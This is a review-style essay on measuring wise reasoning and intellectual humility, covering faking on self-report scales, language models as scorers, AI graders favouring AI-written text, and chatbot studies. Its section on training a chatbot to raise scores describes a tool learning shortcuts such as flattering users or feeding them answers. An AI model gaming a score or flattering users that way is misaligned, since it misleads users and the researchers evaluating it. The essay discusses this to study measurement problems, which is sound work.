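On her better day, Maya earned full marks for perspective-taking by guessing that a care home reminds her brother of the ward where their mother died. But perhaps he is worried about the fees, or has promised their father something she doesn't know about. If so, a letter reassuring him that the home is nothing like a hospital wouldn't address his concern and might annoy him.

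Lees and Young argue that wise people should be more accurate than others about what people think and feel. As of 2020, they knew of no study that had tested whether people who score higher on wisdom measures are more accurate in this way. There are reasons to doubt that they are. People tend to assume that others think as they do, and they rely on stereotypes. Accuracy also seems to depend more on the relationship between two people than on a general ability to judge what others think and feel.

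Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) found that trying to take another person's perspective did not make people more accurate about it. Maya would probably learn more from asking her brother why he objects than from spending an hour imagining his reasons. The chatbot's suggestion that he feels guilty about living so far away sounds perceptive and might raise her score, but it is also a guess, since the chatbot has never spoken to him.

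Researchers can check whether Maya understands her brother's view, even though they can't check whether her decision about the care home is right. They could ask her what he thinks, ask him too, and compare the replies. His account might not be complete or candid, but it would be a much better standard than a rater's impression that Maya sounds understanding.

Describing someone's view accurately doesn't show whether that view is right. Kristjánsson and colleagues point out that perspective-taking shows how others see things, which may not be the most appropriate way to see them. Even if Huckleberry Finn could describe a slaveholder's opinion perfectly, he should still reject it.

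### What a score can still show

A score is evidence of what a person considered, or reports having considered, on one occasion. If people who talked to a chatbot mention more possible outcomes than people who thought alone, researchers can report that difference, but they can't conclude that the chatbot made people wiser or that its users made better decisions. The correlations between SWIS scores and cooperation or balanced goals don't justify these conclusions either, because cooperating can be the wrong choice.

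Glück and Weststrate defend judging behaviour by its process. They argue that wise behaviour is still wise if things go badly, just as an aggressive act is still aggressive if it hurts nobody. They also expect wise behaviour to make good outcomes more likely, but researchers have hardly begun to test that prediction on real decisions.

If Swartwood is right that the components are prerequisites of practical wisdom, we can learn more from a low score than from a high one. A person who never considers anyone else's view of a family decision probably lacks something that wisdom requires, but a person who considers every view may still choose badly. A low score is still not conclusive, because people don't write down everything they think and some situations call for quick action.

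What a rise in score means also depends on the starting score. Almost any increase from Maya's bad-day score of 0 would mean that she had noticed something relevant she had been ignoring. Going from 7 to 8 would only require her to add that her view might be wrong, and whether that improved her judgment would depend on how good her reasons were.

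## How easily can the scores be faked?

Maya could turn her 7 into an 8 by writing "I may be wrong about this" without believing it. On a questionnaire, she would only need to choose higher numbers. People who complete the SWIS anonymously, with nothing to gain, show little sign of inflating their answers, but nobody appears to have tested how people answer when they want to look wise. Coded accounts are harder to fake, at least for people who don't know what the raters are looking for.

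### Four ways a score can rise

Suppose Maya takes part in a study of the chatbot. She completes the SWIS about last Sunday's phone call and scores 2.71. She then talks to the chatbot for an hour and completes the scale again. Her second score could be higher for at least four reasons other than better reasoning.

The most obvious way to fake a score is impression management, which means deliberately answering to look good to others. Maya knows she hardly questioned her own opinion and never looked at the quarrel as an outsider would, but she doesn't want the researchers to think badly of her. If she gave herself a 4 on all eight items about these two things, her total would rise from 57 to 75 and her score from 2.71 to 3.57.

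Someone who is trying to be honest can produce the same scores through self-deception. Seitz (2026), in *Disentangling Substantive Traits and Faking in High-Stakes Personality Assessments*, describes self-deception as a tendency to improve one's private self-image, whereas impression management is aimed at other people. Maya may give herself a 4 for seeing her brother's side because she remembers telling him "I know this is hard for you" but forgets that she hung up on him right afterward.

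A demand effect occurs when participants change their answers because they have guessed what the researchers hope to find. Someone who gets the same 21 questions before and after an hour with a chatbot can easily guess this. If Maya liked the chatbot, she may choose higher numbers to help the researchers, even if she doesn't care how she looks. A demand effect may also have occurred when Brienza, Kung and Chao's exercise raised SWIS scores but hardly changed attitudes, and it is a concern in studies of AI-led humility training.

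People can also learn which phrases earn points, which mainly affects coded accounts. After reading an article about wise reasoning, Maya could take her bad-day answer and add a few remarks:

> I may be wrong, of course, and nobody can know what will happen. I understand that my brother sees it differently. But Dad needs to move in now, while the home has a room free, and if my brother won't agree, I'll arrange it myself.

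Maya's original answer scored 0 out of 8. A lenient rater might give this one a 3, with a point each for humility, uncertainty and perspective-taking, even though she still hasn't considered what she might be wrong about or why her brother disagrees. Under a stricter codebook that required her to state those things, she would still score 0.

Random assignment protects an experiment against some of this. If chance decides who talks to the chatbot and who thinks alone, both groups should contain about the same number of people who habitually flatter themselves, so the comparison will still be fair. It becomes unfair if using the chatbot changes how much people inflate their answers. That could easily happen, because its users may want to make it look good and may have picked up phrases from it. If one in five of them raised every answer by a point, the group's average would rise by 0.2 points,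 about as much as the real gain a good AI tool might produce.

### When nothing is at stake

To check whether people inflate their answers, psychologists often give them a second questionnaire of claims that are too good to be true. Brienza and colleagues used one with 20 items on self-deception, such as "I never regret my decisions", and 20 on impression management, such as "I never cover up my mistakes". Participants got a point for each extreme answer. If people with more points also score higher on a wisdom scale, some of the high scorers may be inflating their answers.

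| Scale | Correlation with self-deception | Correlation with impression management |
|---|---|---|
| SWIS | −.05 | .07 |
| Webster's scale | .17 | .22 |
| Ardelt's scale | .36 | .40 |
| Self-Transcendence Inventory | .23 | .24 |
| SWIS items reworded as general statements | .17 | .30 |

Impression management shares 16 per cent of its variance with Ardelt's scale but only about half a per cent with the SWIS. The SWIS figures come from about 700 people, so the true correlation with impression management is unlikely to be much above .14. The SWIS items on compromise correlated with impression management slightly more strongly than the rest (.13), perhaps because people particularly like to be seen as willing to compromise.

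Ardelt's scale has the highest correlations in the table, despite its many reverse-worded items. Earlier results for the global self-reports are inconsistent. According to Glück and colleagues, Ardelt had found no link between her scale and social desirability, the tendency to give answers that other people would approve of. Taylor and two colleagues, one of them Webster, then tested 176 adults, most of them Australian, and found this bias in Ardelt's scale but not in Webster's (2011). They also found a correlation of .26 between Webster's scale and self-deception, so the finding of no bias seems to apply mainly to impression management. Brienza and colleagues later found that Webster's scale correlated with impression management too.

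Brienza and colleagues attribute the SWIS's better performance to its focus on one concrete event, because similar items about people's general habits (the last row of the table) did correlate with both kinds of bias. This is plausible, but the comparison isn't a clean test. The general version went to about 500 Canadian students, while the SWIS figures come from adults recruited online. The students also completed a much shorter measure of bias, with five items on self-deception and five on impression management, and the researchers dropped two of the impression management items as unreliable. An experiment that randomly assigned people to one version or the other would be more convincing.

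Research has cast doubt on whether the bias questionnaires, or "lie scales", are valid, as Röhner, Degro and colleagues (2025) note in *A Registered Report to Disentangle the Effects of Frame of Reference*. Someone who truthfully reports never covering up a mistake gets the same point as someone who lies about it. Some of the correlation with Ardelt's scale may therefore come from kind and honest people who truthfully score high on both. A correlation near zero is also weaker evidence for the SWIS than it seems, because the lie scale may miss people who were pretending.

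### When people want a high score

A larger problem, which even a perfect lie scale wouldn't solve, is that participants in the SWIS studies had little reason to inflate their scores. They were anonymous, and most of them received 50 cents or course credit whatever they answered. The low correlations suggest that they didn't inflate their scores much, but don't show whether they could have.

Measuring how easily people can fake their scores would require an experiment that randomly assigns some people to answer honestly and others to try to look as wise as possible. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment for the SWIS or any other wisdom questionnaire. The closest thing is an exercise in Glück's textbook chapter on wisdom, which has readers answer ten items from a short wisdom scale twice, once as themselves and once as they think a very wise person would. Glück expects readers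 to find faking quite easy.

Faking a high score should be just as easy on the SWIS. All 21 items are scored in the same direction, so anyone who answers 5 throughout gets a perfect score. People can also raise their scores without lying, because they choose which conflict to describe. Maya could describe a disagreement with a colleague that she handled well instead of the call with her brother, and answer every item truthfully.

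#### How large would the effect be?

Psychologists have spent decades studying faking on personality questionnaires, which work in much the same way as wisdom questionnaires. Seitz cites a 2021 meta-analysis by Hu and Connelly, which covered studies comparing the same people's answers when something was at stake, as in a job application, and when nothing was. Average scores differed by at least half a standard deviation. On the SWIS, half a standard deviation would be about 0.36 points, which is more than the gain from self-distancing in either diary experiment.

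That figure is probably too high for an anonymous chatbot study, where participants aren't competing for anything. It would be a better guide if an employer used the SWIS to choose managers, or if a school graded students on it after a course with an AI tutor.

People also differ in how much they fake. Seitz reports one estimate that 56 per cent of job applicants exaggerate their good qualities and 17 per cent make claims that are simply false. Researchers therefore can't correct the scores by subtracting the same amount from everyone, and the people at the top of the ranking may be there because they exaggerated most.

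Faking can make a questionnaire look more reliable. In one sample of job applicants, correlations between five broad personality traits ranged from .52 to .81, compared with .17 to .43 in ordinary research, apparently because applicants raised their scores on all the traits at once. If people did this on the SWIS, its five groups of items would correlate more strongly and Cronbach's alpha would rise, even though the scores would be less informative.

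People can also fake a questionnaire about humility. Röhner, Degro and colleagues had 309 people complete personality scales both under ordinary instructions and as if they were applying for a job. Average scores shifted on all the scales, including one for Honesty-Humility, a trait that includes sincerity and modesty. The researchers had suspected that imagining a job application might make people think of how they behave at work, where they may really be different. But when they reworded the items to be about work, the effect of the application was no smaller. A study that asked people to try to look wise would need a similar check, since they might recall different conflicts and answer honestly about them.

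#### Knowing how the scoring works

People fake more when they understand the scoring. In *What if applicants knew how personality tests are scored?*, König, Jansen and Lüscher Mathieu (2017) gave 187 Swiss management assistants a job advertisement and a 60-item personality questionnaire to complete as applicants. The best 5 per cent would win 50 francs. All read that "strongly agree" is the best answer to an item about a desirable trait. Half also read two paragraphs explaining that testers simply average the answers for each trait. Half an hour later, everyone completed the questionnaire again, honestly.

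Those two paragraphs increased faking by about half a standard deviation for conscientiousness and by about 0.3 for extraversion and agreeableness. The effects on openness and emotional stability were smaller and not statistically significant. The information probably helped because applicants often imagine the scoring is more sophisticated than it is. In earlier interviews, some had worried that extreme answers would make them look stubborn, and others that the test would check for consistency. Even so, most people in the informed group claimed much less than they could have. Only 13 per cent of them reached the maximum score for conscientiousness, and hardly anyone did for the other traits.

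The SWIS items and their scoring are public, and the four components of wise reasoning can be listed in a few lines. A participant who looks them up, or asks a chatbot about them, will know more than the informed group in Switzerland did.

Researchers can't reliably catch people who fake. Röhner, Schütz and Ziegler (2025), in *Faking in Self-Report Personality Scales*, analysed 533 descriptions of how people had faked a questionnaire when asked to. They identified 22 general and 13 more specific tactics, including playing a role and taking steps to avoid detection, and many people had combined several. Röhner and colleagues add that psychologists have looked for accurate ways to detect or prevent faking for over a hundred years, without success.

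### Asking people to respond wisely

Glück considers open-ended tasks much harder to fake than questionnaires, unless people know the criteria. *Thin-Slice Measurement of Wisdom*, however, counts both thinking-aloud tasks and questionnaires among the methods that let people give socially desirable answers. Both positions are partly right, because a participant in a Berlin interview can try to impress the interviewer, but trying only helps if they know what an impressive answer contains and can produce it.

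In an experiment published in 2006, Judith Glück and Paul Baltes tested whether trying to be wise helps. They asked some people to "try to give a wise response" to difficult life problems. According to Evidence-Based Wisdom's *Using the Concept of Wisdom to Enhance the Expression of Wisdom Knowledge*, a summary of their paper, the 318 participants came from three age groups. Some received one of three versions of the wisdom instruction, which emphasized the idea of wisdom to different degrees. Others received an instruction about intelligence, and a control group received neither.

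The wisdom instructions had no general effect. People who already had many of the resources that support wisdom, such as intelligence, openness and rich life experience, improved somewhat. People with few of these resources gave worse answers than without the instructions. This may be because they imitated how they thought a wise person sounds, perhaps with proverbs and grand statements, and paid less attention to the problem.

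This is the best available evidence that people can't raise a coded score just by wanting to. In the self-distancing experiments, by contrast, a simple instruction did raise scores, but "think about this using your own name" gives people something to do, not just a goal like "try to be wise". A third instruction worth testing would tell people what the raters reward: "mention what you don't know, how others see it, how things might change and what compromise is possible". That would probably raise scores more than the appeal to wisdom did, since it would remove the main obstacle to faking an account.

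The result also suggests that group averages can hide effects. A chatbot that encouraged everyone to "think wisely" might help people who were well prepared and harm those who weren't, and a study that compared only the averages would find no effect.

### Is a performance on request fake?

Maya may not be faking if she writes a much better account after someone asks her to be wise. Personality researchers disagree about a similar question with job applicants. Seitz explains that some regard successful faking as a social skill, because people who can work out what an employer wants to hear may also know how to behave once they have the job. The ability to recognise what a test measures does correlate with intelligence and with actual performance. Röhner, Degro and colleagues argue instead that changes in answers due to faking carry over into behaviour only temporarily, if at all.

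How easily wise-reasoning scores can be faked depends on the instrument. When Maya completes the SWIS, she reports how she reasoned last Sunday. She can't change that reasoning now, so if she raises her answers because someone has asked her to look wise, the new answers are false.

A coded account is harder to fake than a questionnaire because Maya has to produce it on the spot. If she writes that her brother watched their mother die on a hospital ward and may see a care home as the same thing, she has thought of a specific reason for his view, whatever her motive for writing it down. She can deliberately write an account that shows worse reasoning than she is capable of, but not one that shows better reasoning. This holds only for remarks with real content. Anyone can write "I understand that my brother sees it differently", so a codebook that gives points for such phrases is easy to exploit.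 It also holds only if the ideas are Maya's own, and they may not be if she has a chatbot at hand.

It is therefore worth knowing both how wisely Maya can reason when asked to and how wisely she reasons unprompted. If she scores 7 when asked to respond wisely and 2 when simply asked what will happen next, she has the ability but isn't using it, and her brother mostly experiences the reasoning that scored 2. The Waterloo prompts are better for measuring how she tends to reason because they don't hint at what the raters are looking for. But the same prompts are no longer neutral if a researcher has just shown her a lesson on wise reasoning.

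People who fake wise reasoning to score well may end up doing some of it. Someone who considers her brother's reasons only to earn points has still considered them, and may find that one of them is good. Researchers could test whether the effort had become a habit by looking at how participants reason about a new conflict some weeks later, with no instruction and no reminder of the study.

### The humility paradox

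Humility scores can also be too low, because humble people may underrate their own humility. Glück and colleagues point out that truly wise people are unlikely to declare themselves wise, which Glück and Weststrate call a "modesty paradox".

In the Austrian study by Glück and colleagues, people nominated as wise scored higher than others on all three questionnaires, so the evidence doesn't support the strongest form of the paradox, in which the wisest people get the lowest scores. But a scale that works on average can still underrate the people most aware of their faults. The global self-reports show some sign of this, since people who score high on them also tend to think themselves less biased than the average American.

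The wording of the SWIS should reduce the problem. A modest person can more easily report that they "double-checked" an opinion than agree that they are humble, because reporting an action isn't self-praise. But they still have to decide whether they did it "somewhat" or "very much", and a person with high standards will expect more checking before they answer "very much".

This matters for research on AI because a conversation can change someone's standards. Suppose the chatbot helps Maya realise that she spent most of last Sunday's call waiting for her brother to stop talking. If she rated that call again, she might lower her four answers about his perspective from 2, 4, 2 and 3 to 1, 2, 1 and 2. Her score would fall from 2.71 to 2.48 because she now understood her behaviour better. A chatbot that told her how patient she had been could raise the same score. A study that relied on her ratings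 alone would rank the flattering chatbot above the helpful one.

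## What changes when an AI helps to write or score the answers?

If someone else scores Maya's account, her opinion of her own patience no longer affects the result. Trained raters are expensive, so researchers have begun using language models to score accounts. The models' scores agree fairly well with those of human coders, though less well on intellectual humility. A greater problem is that Maya may have used a chatbot to help her think or write, in which case her score partly reflects the chatbot's ideas. If the same model advises her, drafts her sentences and grades them, a high score is very weak evidence of how she reasons.

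### How well language models score

In *Shadows of wisdom*, an early test, Stavropoulos, Crone and Grossmann (2024) checked whether language models would label people's reflections on a workplace conflict as expert coders had. The reflections came from 347 Canadian and American adults, and the labels covered features including humility, perspective-taking, open-mindedness and the search for a compromise. The researchers gave GPT-4 either instructions alone (zero-shot) or instructions with a few scored examples (few-shot). They also fine-tuned a smaller model, RoBERTa, on emotional language and combined it with a simple statistical classifier.

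The models agreed with the coders more than 80 per cent of the time. The median kappa for the best models was .80, slightly higher than that of Brienza and colleagues' two human raters on the texts about Crimea. F1 scores were above 0.85, which means the models found most of the accounts that showed a feature and rarely credited accounts that didn't. Few-shot GPT-4 and the RoBERTa classifier did best, but both were somewhat worse at recognising humility.

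Humility may be harder to recognise than compromise, which usually appears as a proposal. The same words can express humility or its opposite. If Maya writes "I don't know why he does this", she may be admitting that she doesn't understand her brother, or she may be complaining about him.

Humility has also been difficult to label in political arguments. In *Detecting and Enhancing Intellectual Humility in Online Political Discourse*, D'Alonzo, Chen and colleagues (2026) had three coders label Reddit posts. After several rounds of practice, the coders' average agreement (kappa) was only 0.63, so they settled the remaining disagreements together. The final set contained 359 posts, 75 of them labeled humble. The table lists the reasons for that label and how well the coders had agreed on each.

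| Reason for counting a post as humble | Posts | Kappa between coders |
|---|---|---|
| States a personal belief without contempt | 54 | .87 |
| Seeks new information | 18 | .91 |
| Engages respectfully with other views | 11 | .38 |
| Recognises limits of one's knowledge or beliefs | 8 | 1.00 |

Only the last row closely matches intellectual humility as psychologists usually define it, and it covers just 8 posts. Most of the other posts qualified because the writer expressed an opinion politely, for example with "I think" or "imo" (in my opinion). A model could therefore reproduce these labels perfectly and still be measuring mainly politeness.

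GPT-4.1 then sorted the same posts into humble, neutral and arrogant. Its average F1 was 0.74, compared with 0.47 for random guessing, and it misclassified about 40 per cent of the humble posts as neutral. D'Alonzo and colleagues left examples out of the prompt because they had noticed the model relying too heavily on particular features of them. Stavropoulos and colleagues, however, had found examples helpful, so researchers need to test their prompt on their own codebook and texts.

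They should also report agreement for each component. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compares a human rater's judgments of political messages written by chatbots with a language model's. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that gives partial credit for near misses, was .76 for concrete alternatives and compromise but .58 for appeals to morals and values. The human rater also gave more weight to uncertain language than the model did, which would affect a score for recognising uncertainty.

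#### Agreement with people is not enough

When a language model and a human coder disagree about Maya's humility, the coder may be wrong. *From Lexicons to Large Language Models* compares methods for detecting qualities such as empathy and resilience in text. People's accuracy depended on whether their own reasoning ability or emotional skill suited the quality they were coding. Language models matched or outperformed the established methods and were more consistent.

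A stronger test is whether a model's scores predict something outside the text. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues had models rate people's personalities from spontaneous streams of thought and daily video diaries. The ratings agreed with the people's own questionnaire answers and predicted their daily behaviour and mental health. Nobody appears to have run such a test on wise-reasoning scores from a language model.

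Results for personality don't all favour off-the-shelf models. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* also compares scores from text with people's self-reports. Fine-tuned models did best and zero-shot scoring did worst, although every method showed some validity.

A model's scores for empathy can also be only weakly related to people's preferences. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), people compared pairs of conversations that a language model had also scored. Each additional point between the model's two scores multiplied the odds that people preferred the higher-scoring conversation by only 1.15, which would turn an even chance into about 53 per cent. Maya's brother might see little difference between two letters that a model scored quite differently.

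### Automatic scores in use

Arun, Vader and colleagues (2025), in *Chrysalis*, used GPT-4o to judge whether messages from 36 computer science students showed humility, for instance by admitting incomplete understanding or being open to correction. Each student first taught a topic to an AI playing an ignorant pupil, then learned another topic from an AI tutor. On average, 24 per cent of a student's messages to the tutor showed humility, compared with 10 per cent of those to the pupil.

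The same students took both roles, so the difference in their humility must come from the situation rather than their character. Arun and colleagues suggest that people find it more acceptable to express uncertainty as a learner than as a teacher. The order may also have contributed, because everyone taught first. A chatbot could therefore change Maya's score merely by taking a different role. She would probably admit to more ignorance if it explained dementia to her than if it asked her to explain her family.

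Arun and colleagues support their method by citing Stavropoulos and colleagues, who found agreement of over 80 per cent. But that figure comes from reflections on a workplace conflict, whereas a typical message to the AI tutor was nine words long and about a topic such as neural networks. Percentage agreement also makes a scorer look more accurate than it is when a feature is rare, as humility was in the messages to the pupil.

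The CONSIDER prototype goes further by showing the assessment to the user. Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues designed it for topics such as abortion and immigration (*Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, 2026). One AI agent helps the user state their position, a second builds a set of opposing values, and a third argues from those values. Afterwards, another model assesses the user's "epistemic humility" by checking whether they admitted to being unsure or not knowing enough, and whether they took the opposing arguments seriously. Sixteen experts tried the prototype in February 2026, but the team has not yet tested how it affects users or whether its humility assessments are accurate.

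#### Learning to please the scorer

Showing people their assessment may help them. If CONSIDER showed Maya that she had never answered the argument about her father's wishes, she could go back and think about it. But if it showed her only that her humility was low, the easiest response would be to add "you may well be right" to her next few messages.

Hohnen-Ford and colleagues warn of "play-to-win engagement", in which users treat the disagreement as a debate to win. If these users could see a humility score, they might try to maximize that too. A CONSIDER user can try a phrase, see how the assessment changes and try again, unlike someone faking a single written account. After ten conversations, a rising score could reflect either better thinking or knowledge of which phrases raise the score.

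### Whose reasoning is in the text?

Maya's better-day answer scored 7 out of 8. Suppose she wrote it after talking to the chatbot, and the conversation log shows where each idea first appeared. She had said that nobody could predict how her father's hip would heal. The chatbot had suggested that a care home might remind her brother of the hospital ward, that her father might fear for his house, and that the family could pay for a carer until March. The chatbot therefore supplied the ideas that earned 4 of the 7 points, 2 for perspective-taking and 2 for compromise.

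A score of 7 is probably too high for Maya's own reasoning, but 3 may be too low. She might have thought of the hospital ward without help, and she had to recognise that the suggestion fitted her brother. People also get good ideas from friends and then use them in their own reasoning. Researchers can see from the log who mentioned an idea first, but not how well Maya understood it. To find that out, they would need to see how she handles a new problem on her own.

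Blocking copy and paste doesn't solve this. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, had 200 American adults write advice on three real dilemmas from Reddit, using an editor that didn't allow pasting. In one dilemma, which is similar to Maya's, a 23-year-old who provides most of the care for a younger sibling with a learning disability has signed a tenancy agreement for a place two hours away.

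Everyone worked on the first and third dilemmas without AI. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned 50 people each to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and another 50 to a control group. The chatbots had instructions to act as a "thinking partner" without promoting any values, recommending an action or settling the question. People assigned to a chatbot talked to it for up to ten minutes. The control group read a fixed AI-written passage that restated considerations already in the dilemma.

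To find traces of the conversation, the researchers compared each person's advice with the messages their own chatbot had sent them, and then with messages the same chatbot had sent to someone else about the same dilemma. They needed the second comparison because any two texts about moving out will share some vocabulary. The share of a person's content words that also appeared in the chatbot's messages was 5 to 7 percentage points higher for their own conversation than for the other person's, and the meaning was closer too. But the longest run of content words shared by the advice and the chatbot's messages averaged under two words, so a search for copied sentences would have found almost nothing.

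Participants used their conversations in different ways, and their advice did not become detectably more alike, so a researcher who looked only for growing similarity between them would have missed the chatbots' influence. Their advice also tended to stay closer to a single theme after a conversation, but this effect was statistically significant only for ChatGPT and was gone by the next dilemma.

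### A change in values that the score could miss

Rahman and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the conversations would change what people cared about. After each piece of advice, participants rated 19 short descriptions of people with different values, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". The researchers subtracted each person's average rating, so that someone who chose high numbers throughout would gain nothing by it, and calculated:

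personal focus = (4 × openness + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × self-transcendence) / 10

Openness to change covers values such as independence, self-enhancement covers achievement and power, conservation covers security and tradition, and self-transcendence covers concern for other people and the wider world. The numbers reflect how many items measure each group of values.

People who had talked to a chatbot moved towards personal focus by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than the control group, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. All three chatbots had a similar effect, which came mainly from higher ratings for self-enhancement. Participants' original ratings for self-transcendence hardly changed, so they still cared about others, but their own success had become more important to them by comparison. After the third dilemma, the difference from the control group had almost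 disappeared.

The chatbots' biases may explain the direction of the shift, since earlier studies found that such models' answers favour the values of Western, individualistic societies. But people who used a chatbot also spent about four minutes longer on the task than those who read the passage, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the conversation from the effect of extra time to think. Rahman and colleagues also didn't score which option people recommended, so we don't know whether the shift changed anyone's advice. Participants were advising strangers, and someone with a personal stake might respond differently.

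How favourably people rated the chatbot did not predict how far their values moved. A wise-reasoning score might not reveal the movement either. Here are two proposals that Maya could make to her brother:

> Let's pay for a morning carer until March, since Dad so badly wants to stay. I'll put off applying for the promotion, and then we can look at it again together.

> Let's try the home until March, since I can't let this promotion go. You could have Dad at Christmas, and then we can look at it again together.

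Both proposals offer a trial period, a concession and a joint review, so a rater could give each 2 out of 2 for compromise. Maya could also give herself the same SWIS scores in both cases. The proposals differ in how much weight she gives her career and her father's wishes, which neither instrument measures.

This is an inference, since Rahman and colleagues did not measure wise reasoning. Researchers could check it by adding a values questionnaire right after the conversation. Even a brief shift could matter, because people often make a decision or write to someone soon after talking with a chatbot. Maya, who waits until the next day to write to her brother, might be less affected.

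### One model as coach, author and grader

In an experiment by D'Alonzo and colleagues, the same model helped to write comments and scored them. The researchers had 355 Americans discuss abortion, climate change or immigration with AI characters on an imitation social media site. For about half of the participants, GPT-4.1 checked each comment before it appeared. If it didn't class the comment as humble, a second GPT-4.1 prompt suggested how to make it so. Participants could post the suggested version, adapt it or keep their own. The researchers also used GPT-4.1's classifications as the outcome measure.

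The feedback raised scores by about a quarter of a point on a scale from −1 (arrogant) to 1 (humble), but it had no effect on how humble people said they were. D'Alonzo and colleagues suggest that people may be slow to notice a change in themselves, or may not think that talking to bots reflects on their character. A simpler possible explanation is that people may have posted the suggested wording, which GPT-4.1 had written to score well and then graded itself.

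Other users of a real site might still benefit, because considerate comments are more pleasant to read, whoever wrote them. But the result isn't good evidence that the commenters reasoned more humbly.

#### Do AI graders prefer AI prose?

Even if Maya wrote every sentence herself, an AI grader might give her a higher score for sounding like a chatbot. In a hiring study described by the University of Maryland's Smith School of Business (2026), applicants who used the same AI system as the employer's screening tool were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own applications. heise online's *AI systems prefer their own texts* reports another study in which language models favoured AI-written texts. Human raters showed a much weaker preference or none, so better quality is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

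A model that gives its own answers higher marks may be biased, or its answers may really be better. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues therefore compare the model's marks with independent judgments of quality. A detailed codebook doesn't necessarily prevent bias, since models also favour their own outputs when they grade against a rubric (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*). In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang and colleagues (2026) reduced the bias by 31.5 per cent on average by having models judge several dimensions in a structured way.

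None of these studies used a wise-reasoning codebook, and nobody appears to have published scores for the newest models on the SWIS or the Waterloo prompts. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (2026) reports the closest result. Language models and human experts assessed cases for disability certification and completed a humility questionnaire, on which the models averaged 41.4 and the experts 29.0. Higher humility scores did not go with more consistent decisions in either group. Models that readily describe themselves as humble may well pass humble-sounding phrases on to their users.

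In an experiment, a grader's preference for such phrases could look like a benefit of the chatbot. Suppose scores out of 8 have a standard deviation of 2, and the grader adds half a point to any answer that sounds like a chatbot. If everyone in the chatbot group has picked up that style, the group will lead by 0.25 standard deviations without reasoning any better. That is about as large as the gain from keeping a diary in the third person for a week.

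#### Partial remedies

Researchers can grade answers with a different model from the one that wrote them. In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026), a study of moral reasoning by AI systems, Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini each coded only the other models' responses. Where the graders disagreed, the researchers used the code that counted against their hypothesis.

Not letting a model grade its own text should keep it from favoring that text over other models' writing. But in the hiring study, that preference was smaller and less consistent than the preference for AI-written over human-written applications. So if Maya talks to Claude and Gemini grades her, Gemini may still favor AI-written text over human-written text.

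Researchers can check directly whether the model is scoring style by having human raters score some accounts from both groups without knowing who used a chatbot. If the raters give both groups an average of 4.0, while the model gives 4.0 to the unaided group and 4.5 to the chatbot group, the model is probably giving higher scores for style. Good agreement between the model and human raters on accounts that people wrote alone, like a high kappa in an earlier validation study, would not reveal this.

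### Training a tool to raise the score

A developer might measure wise reasoning and also train a chatbot to increase it. The chatbot would try different replies, a grader would score what users wrote afterwards, and training would make the replies that led to high scores more common. After this training, a high score no longer shows that the chatbot helps people think, because the chatbot may have learned an easier way to raise scores.

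Suppose the chatbot tries two replies with people in Maya's position. The first asks, "What do you think your brother is afraid of?" Four in ten users come up with a specific answer and earn 2 points for it, an average gain of 0.8. The second tells them, "Your brother may be afraid that your father will feel abandoned." Nine in ten repeat this in their letters, for an average gain of 1.8. Training would favour the second reply, although the first led more people to work out an answer for themselves.

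The shortcut a chatbot learns would depend on the measure used to train it. Training on SWIS answers would reward it for telling Maya how patient she had been, a form of sycophancy. Training on the Reddit codebook could produce a tool that gets people to add "in my opinion" to whatever they already believed. And since more humility never lowers the score, a tool could raise it by making Maya doubt the pharmacist's warning about her father's medicines.

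Hohnen-Ford and colleagues call the choice of what such a tool should aim for "the goal problem". They criticise chatbots whose designers count any move towards the middle of a political scale as success. Someone who moves from 7 to 4 on immigration may have reconsidered, grown tired or deferred to the machine, and the score would be the same in each case. Training on that score risks "treating weakened conviction as epistemic improvement". The same objection would apply to CONSIDER's humility assessment if a developer used it as a training target.

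Repeated use could make the problem worse. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues worry about "belief offloading", in which people rely on an AI to form and maintain their moral beliefs and gradually adopt its vocabulary. CONSIDER asks users to confirm or correct its summary of their position, but this only partly protects against the problem. If the tool and the grader also came from the same family of models, training could push the tool towards the style that the grader scores highly, and users would pick up that style. Their scores might then rise for months as they came to sound more like the grader.

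Developers could still use the scores to find conversations in which users never considered anyone else's view, and read those conversations to see what went wrong. To judge whether a trained tool works, they would need a measure not used in its training. For example, they could compare Maya's account of her brother's reasons with his own.

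## What have experiments with AI found so far?

Only one study, a conference poster, appears to have measured wise reasoning as a whole after people deliberated with an AI system. At least four research teams have measured a single component, intellectual humility. Others have measured related outcomes, such as how sure people are that they were in the right. Chatbots that taught humility, or that argued with people while showing interest in their views, raised humility scores a little. Chatbots that took the user's side left people surer that they were in the right and less willing to apologise than chatbots that disapproved.

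A poster by Wen and Ma (2026), *AI-Guided Value Clarification and Wise Reasoning*, reports on 111 Chinese university students. Reflection guided by AI made the students clearer about their values and gave them a stronger sense of authenticity and agency. But Wen and Ma credit the improvement in wise reasoning to prompts in a questionnaire, not to the AI. Their abstract doesn't name the measure or give the size of any effect. The sample was also so small that, even if the students formed just two equal groups, the study would detect a gain of 0.3 standard deviations (about what self-distancing achieves) only one time in three.

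The remaining evidence is indirect, like the shift in values that Rahman and colleagues found.

### A twelve-minute lesson in humility

Mahjabin and Baten (2026), in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, recruited 400 American adults online and had half of them talk to GPT-4.1 about three aspects of intellectual humility: knowing the limits of one's knowledge, being open to opposing views, and revising beliefs when the evidence is strong. These participants spent four minutes explaining the ideas in their own words, four applying them to scenarios, and then four giving and defending examples of situations in which humility helps or a lack of it causes trouble. The chatbot kept its replies to about 20 to 40 words and asked one open question each time. The other half talked to the same model for the same length of time about health care, firefighters,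 or whether cats are better than dogs.

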